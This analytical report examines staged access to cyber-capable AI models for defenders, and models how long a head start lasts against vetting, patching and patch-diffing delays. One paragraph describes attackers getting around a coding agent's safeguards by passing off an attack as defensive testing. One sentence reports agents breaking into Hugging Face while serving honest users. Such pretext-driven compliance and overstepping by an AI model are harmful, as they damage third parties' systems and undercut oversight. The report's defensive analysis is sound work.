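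This is a general model with a narrow use, and it gives many more organizations the benefit of Mythos without admitting them to a direct-access program. Anthropic's partners are also building the model into their own products, and by December Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar effort, and by September OpenAI's partners offered more than 35 products and services.

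Attackers can use the findings too, which is the weak point of staged access. Anthropic lets customers scan only code they own, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private folder and present it as their own. Checking whether submitted code matches a public project would catch the simplest version of this trick.

### Why most defenders get a general model

OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, though it also sells tuned variants. In May, just after previewing GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work while keeping the model's broad strengths. It saw a need for GPT-5.5-Cyber only where GPT-5.5 still refused authorized work.

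This makes sense because defenders' daily work, such as reviewing code, reading logs and writing patches, takes much the same skills as ordinary programming and analysis. Giving fewer people a very permissive model is also safer, because attackers then have fewer accounts they can steal to get it.

OpenAI has since trained its variants for skill as well as willingness, but its advice hasn't changed. It reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. The remaining advantage may not last, since OpenAI predicted in April that future models would rapidly exceed the best purpose-built models of the time.

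Anthropic goes further and supplies general models for every kind of security work, including exploit development. This weakens the case for tuned variants, because a provider can give a trusted tester permission through an account setting. It then needs a separate model only if that model is clearly more skilled or if the general model's training makes it refuse.

Both companies sell large general models and have little reason to recommend anything else, so their choices aren't strong evidence against small specialist models. Defenders who fail the checks or aren't allowed to send data outside their organization can't use these programs, and still need a model they can run themselves.

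### Who is left out

Early access favored large, well-connected organizations. Even CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, reportedly got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, two months after the first companies. Axios describes the AI companies as kingmakers, since access to their models has become a competitive advantage in an industry that used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. A security company that is denied access may have to compete with rivals that can offer customers better results.

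Wider programs have helped, but meeting their requirements still costs money. A company's own red team needs evidence such as a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. Small companies often have neither. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply only for the lowest tier of each program, and both programs require a paid plan.

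Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A company that applies after discovering a break-in may have to use the public version while it waits.

Foreign organizations face additional obstacles. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, while OpenAI counts defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users. The two companies disagree about who counts as a defender, so an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by the other.

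### Credits for defenders who can't pay

In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support over six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment is not cash. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It is starting with the United States and plans to include partner countries later.

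The support includes a trial with an organization that shares threat information among American state and local governments. OpenAI will train an initial group of the organization's members, including water system staff, and help them decide which findings to fix first. Free access alone isn't enough for a town with one overworked technician, which may have nobody to act on a long list of flaws.

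Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software. It follows $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. The fund covers patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works.

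The two totals aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers far more kinds of defender and each company decides how to value its own credits. For open-source work, OpenAI lists $17 million in credits and direct support, about half of Anthropic's fund, though maintainers can also apply for help from the $1 billion.

Credits can pay for a lot of scanning. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so reading FreeBSD's 7.5-million-line kernel once would cost about $600 at ten tokens per line. At that price, $35 million would pay for roughly 58,000 readings, not counting the cost of the model's answers and repeated checks. Many volunteer projects are probably shorter on time to check the findings and fix the flaws than on money for scanning. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, run with the security company Trail of Bits, therefore provides expert reviewers as well as models. It covers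 65 open-source projects.

### Who should decide

In April, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to grant access by clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and planned to automate more of the process. A small hospital with good evidence would then have the same chance as a famous company, without anyone at OpenAI having to judge whether it deserved access.

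OpenAI hasn't fully followed this principle. It still reviews each application, partly on whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively. It also chose a limited group of Daybreak Red customers to receive GPT-6 Cyber first. Anthropic began with a closed group but now publishes detailed lists of acceptable evidence. It still doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who provide that evidence, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

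There is a good argument for letting reviewers keep some discretion. Attackers can study a published list of requirements and collect the right documents, while a human reviewer may notice inconsistencies in a company's story. But discretion also makes favoritism harder to detect. Axios notes that selective access lets AI companies both control dangerous abilities and make money from them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also reviews the new application. An independent appeal process would help applicants who suspect a commercial motive.

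According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*, the catch in OpenAI's plan is having to keep bad actors out. But even perfect vetting wouldn't remove the need for other safeguards, because a model can cause harm while working for an honest user, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises Daybreak users to isolate the model from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify what it may access, and add a separate review of risky actions before they run.

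### Government limits on access

Defenders approved by a company may still lose access if a government objects. When Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in response to the US licence requirement of June 2026, even American defenders it had already vetted lost access. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations, with the government's approval.

The episode exposed a risk that applicants cannot remove by providing better evidence. A foreign electric utility might pass every check, build its security work around a hosted model, and then lose access because of a US government decision. This is another reason to keep a downloaded model as a fallback, even if it is weaker.

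Government involvement can also improve vetting. Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable company is a front, which Anthropic would struggle to discover from registration papers. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, though existing Glasswing members didn't need new approval for current models. Most infrastructure operators don't need that tier, since Defense Access covers their usual work. Anthropic is working with the government to make more organizations eligible for Specialized Access, in the US and abroad.

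## How much a head start is worth

Giving defenders a capability first helps only if they can use it before attackers catch up. That time has to cover vetting, finding flaws, writing patches and installing them.

### A model of the race

Start the clock when the first defenders get a new capability. Four numbers then matter, all in months:

- L is the time until attackers have an equally capable model.
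- a is the time a defender waits for access.
- d is the time the defender needs to find the flaws.
- h is the time in which defenders patch half of the flaws that remain.

This leaves L − a − d months for patching. Half the flaws are still open after h months and a quarter after 2h, so

share fixed in time = 1 − 2^(−(L − a − d)/h)

If admission and discovery use up all of L, the share is zero. Epoch AI's October estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggests an L of about 6.5. The values of a, d and h below are assumptions.

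| Case | L | a | d | h | Fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick admission, quick patching | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 79% |
| Quick admission, slow patching | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 41% |
| Slow admission, quick patching | 6.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 58% |
| Slow patching with a longer lead | 9.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 58% |

Slow patching can waste the head start defenders get from a better model. Suppose a developer improves its model enough to stay three months further ahead of attackers. Defenders who need six months to patch half their flaws would still fix only 58% in time. They would need a lead of 15.5 months to fix 79% in time.

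Waiting two extra months for access also puts defenders at a considerable disadvantage. Waiting for a tuned variant such as GPT-6 Cyber can delay them just as long.

The formula has attackers finding no flaws before month L and all of them right after it. Real attackers find some flaws earlier with weaker tools and need time to find the rest, so a patch that arrives after month L often still comes before attackers find the flaw. But some devices never get updates, and if a fifth don't, the 79% becomes 63%. The comparisons between cases are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

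### How long attackers take to catch up

Most estimates of L rely on open-weight models, which attackers can use without a provider's filter. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this falls between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

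The six to seven months run from those two releases to October, when Lee and Barry published their estimate. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so attackers waited only four to five months for it. The shorter figure is a better guide to L, since a head start ends when attackers can get the model. With L at 4.5 months, quick admission and quick patching fix 58% of flaws in time instead of 79%.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a similar gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December the institute judged that the gap had broadly held. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights five months later, in November.

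The gap also seems to depend on the task. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the earlier Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, by 32% to 24%, though it completed no browser exploits.

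So by July, attackers could download a model that sometimes completed a whole attack on a small, badly defended company, but no downloadable model could produce a full browser exploit. Real companies would probably have been harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

This helps date the end of Mythos Preview's head start, which began in April. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced on Anthropic's behalf that similarly capable models had arrived. If GLM-5.3 counts as similarly capable, the head start lasted about four months. But GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic competes with its developer, Z.ai. By a stricter standard, the head start might have lasted seven months, until the arrival of Kimi K3.1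 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in security than in general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on general benchmarks in early December. With a lag of three months, the formula for L would give only 29%, which is probably too pessimistic.

For at least part of the summer, Mythos gave vetted defenders capabilities that attackers couldn't get from a downloadable model. CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was nearly useless at exploiting the flaws it found. Tom Uren argued in Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but that was a few months early.

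### Theft, resale and deception

Attackers sometimes use closed models instead of waiting for one they can download. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group falsely presented the operation to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, then had it do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organizations. The group got into only a few of them. It was using the same closed model as everyone else, so its L for that model was close to zero.

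Attackers can also buy access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that illegal resellers are one source of the cheap AI behind recent attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A resold ordinary account still has the provider's filter. A vetted defender's resold account would be worth much more, and stolen model parameters would be worth the most.

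Suppose attackers have a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of getting a stolen copy at month 3. If they do, defenders with a = d = 1 and h = 2 have one month to patch, and they fix 29% of the flaws in that time. The risk of theft lowers the share they can expect to fix from 79% to 69%. This average understates the loss, because a group able to steal a frontier model is likely to choose valuable targets.

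Other attackers take longer to catch up than the open-weight lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. The finding is about general ability, but it suggests that someone with only a home computer may be several months behind someone who can rent a data-center machine. A head start could therefore still protect against amateurs after spies have caught up.

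### From discovery to an installed patch

Project Glasswing gives the best evidence on the other terms. Its first members had access at launch, so their a was zero. With L at 6.5, d at 1 and h at 2, the formula says they could fix 85% of their flaws in time. For the organizations that joined in June, a was two months, which lowers the share to 70%. For a defender who first got Mythos through the wider October program, the share is zero.

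An estimate of zero is too pessimistic for a defender outside Glasswing, who could already scan code with publicly available models and install patches that Glasswing members had produced. But a program that begins with 50 organizations protects others mainly through the software those organizations maintain.

Discovery was fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month most partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws, and the partners together had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. One month therefore looks like a reasonable value of d for a first batch, though partners kept finding more.

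The 10,000 is a count of finds. Anthropic doesn't give the number of those flaws that its partners fixed, but it does give numbers for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated severe by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and severe | 1,094 |
| Severe flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
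| Severe flaws patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some reports that went straight to maintainers at their request, with only the AI's estimate of severity.)

Most of the loss happened before any maintainer saw a report. People had checked little more than a quarter of the candidates, and 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. In the model, d should therefore include the time for checking and reporting as well as the search, which makes one month too short for open-source software.

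The last two rows give a rough idea of h. Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them. That puts h at about 2.3 months if they had the reports for two weeks on average, or about 4.5 months if they had them for a month. Anthropic says it probably missed some patches, which would make the true h shorter. It also says that severe bugs take two weeks to patch on average, but that figure leaves out the slow ones if it covers only bugs already patched.

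Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Finding more vulnerabilities doesn't help a project in that position. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also says the limits are now checking, maintainers' time and the ability to absorb patches, and it notes that Anthropic hasn't released the raw data behind its figures.

Companies that fix their own code are much faster. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available general model. They needed no privileged access, which suggests that a defender with a backlog of easier flaws may gain more from starting work than from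 getting a stronger model.

A patch protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic's update includes no installation figures. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, such as the 81 severe flaws it found in Firefox, are also counts of discoveries.

Installation adds a second delay to h. Suppose developers take two months to write half of the remaining patches, and users then take another two months to install half of those available. By time t, the share of flaws with an installed patch is

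1 − 2^(−t/2) × (1 + 0.693 × t/2)

With 4.5 months for the whole job, that gives 46%, compared with 79% if every patch took effect as soon as someone wrote it. The number of patches could also slow users down. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" of updates across all their technology, The Record reports. In October alone, the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

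### When a patch gives the flaw away

A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, as FreeBSD's did. They can compare the old code with the new, work out what input the old code mishandles, and build an exploit before everyone has updated.

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But Firefox is open source, so the code for a fix can become public before users can install it. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

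In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could use that gap. They gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files from their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

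Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000. Besides the flaws revealed by published fixes, attacks on the newest versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw that let the model get around Firefox's protections. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October. A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent.

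Keeping the source code secret offers limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source isn't public, and it turned 8 of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

The head-start model therefore needs a second time limit, which starts when a patch becomes public. Before then, defenders may have months to fix the flaw before attackers can find it themselves. Afterwards, users may have only a day or two to install the update before they can be attacked. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so a fix that becomes public early in the week leaves enough time for an attack that takes 12 hours to carry out before the next update. A program that helps defenders produce thousands of patches also gives attackers thousands of these opportunities.

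Patching flaws is still worthwhile, because attackers with good models would find many of them anyway. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time between testing and release. They also advise against releasing fixes together when an attacker could chain the flaws. Volunteer projects that develop everything in public will find it hard to keep fixes private.

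### Whether more investment eventually favors defense

A head start would matter most if the danger were temporary. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. To see why in a simplified case, suppose each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders fix every flaw they find before anyone exploits it. Attackers can then exploit a flaw only if they find it and defenders miss it, which has probability p(1 − p).

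| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Chance that attackers alone find it | Chance of at least one such flaw among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% |

The danger is greatest when both sides search moderately. Attackers find almost nothing when both search little, and by the time both search thoroughly, defenders have already found almost everything. Staged access could let defenders get through the dangerous period first. If a system has 20 flaws, and defenders find 99% of flaws while attackers still find 50%, the chance that attackers find at least one that defenders missed is about 10%.

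The argument depends heavily on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but defenders patch only 80% of their finds in time, attackers have a usable flaw in 99% of such programs, and more searching barely helps. The counts from open-source projects suggest this is a realistic worry. Defenders also have to keep searching because new code brings new flaws. AI now writes much of that code, which could increase or reduce the supply of flaws depending on how carefully developers check it.

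In 2025, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed many ways AI could shift the balance between attackers and defenders, from hardening software to changing attackers' incentives. Models of vulnerability discovery leave out some of these. For instance, an attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more for now because they can use AI more freely. He thinks autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another target, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment with the systems that keep patients alive. This suggests that h will fall more slowly than L, since attackers can adopt a new model on the day they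 get it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) described much the same situation on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

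The two November statements may describe different things. The earlier one compared the large number of newly discovered flaws with how often attackers exploited flaws. The later one concerned attackers who use AI agents to exploit familiar kinds of weakness, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones may be stealthier.

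Many of these attackers use open-weight models or resold access together with ready-made scaffolds designed for authorized testing. The most prominent scaffold is Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The timing fits the estimates of L. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview, and the rise began in September. But scaffolds such as Artex also spread, and the NCSC attributes the rise to the combination. Better detection could also account for part of the increase, because investigators who know what an AI agent's activity looks like will recognize more of it.

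The calm summer doesn't prove that defender-first access worked. Glasswing partners may have fixed the most dangerous flaws before attackers could find them, but attackers may also not have needed new exploits. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September, when the use of zero-days hadn't risen, that criminals had little reason to look for new flaws because they were still doing well with ones that were years old.

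Early access to Mythos helped defenders find unknown flaws, but most of the autumn attacks exploited basic weaknesses that organizations had neglected, so the attacks don't prove that early access failed. They do show that many organizations were slow to fix even well-known weaknesses, which corresponds to a long h in the model.

Disclosures of new flaws are also hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a burst of critical disclosures that some people called "Black October", including a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. The people who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert read this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and patching flaws, but each disclosure also gave attackers a new place to look.

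Anthropic could provide a better test. It knows when Mythos Preview found each flaw and when maintainers received the report, and software makers often know how many users have updated. Matching those dates with later attacks would show how many flaws attackers exploited after defenders found them, and whether the delay was in reporting the flaw, patching it or installing the patch. Comparing software that partners scanned in April with similar software that nobody scanned until autumn would show how much early access helped.
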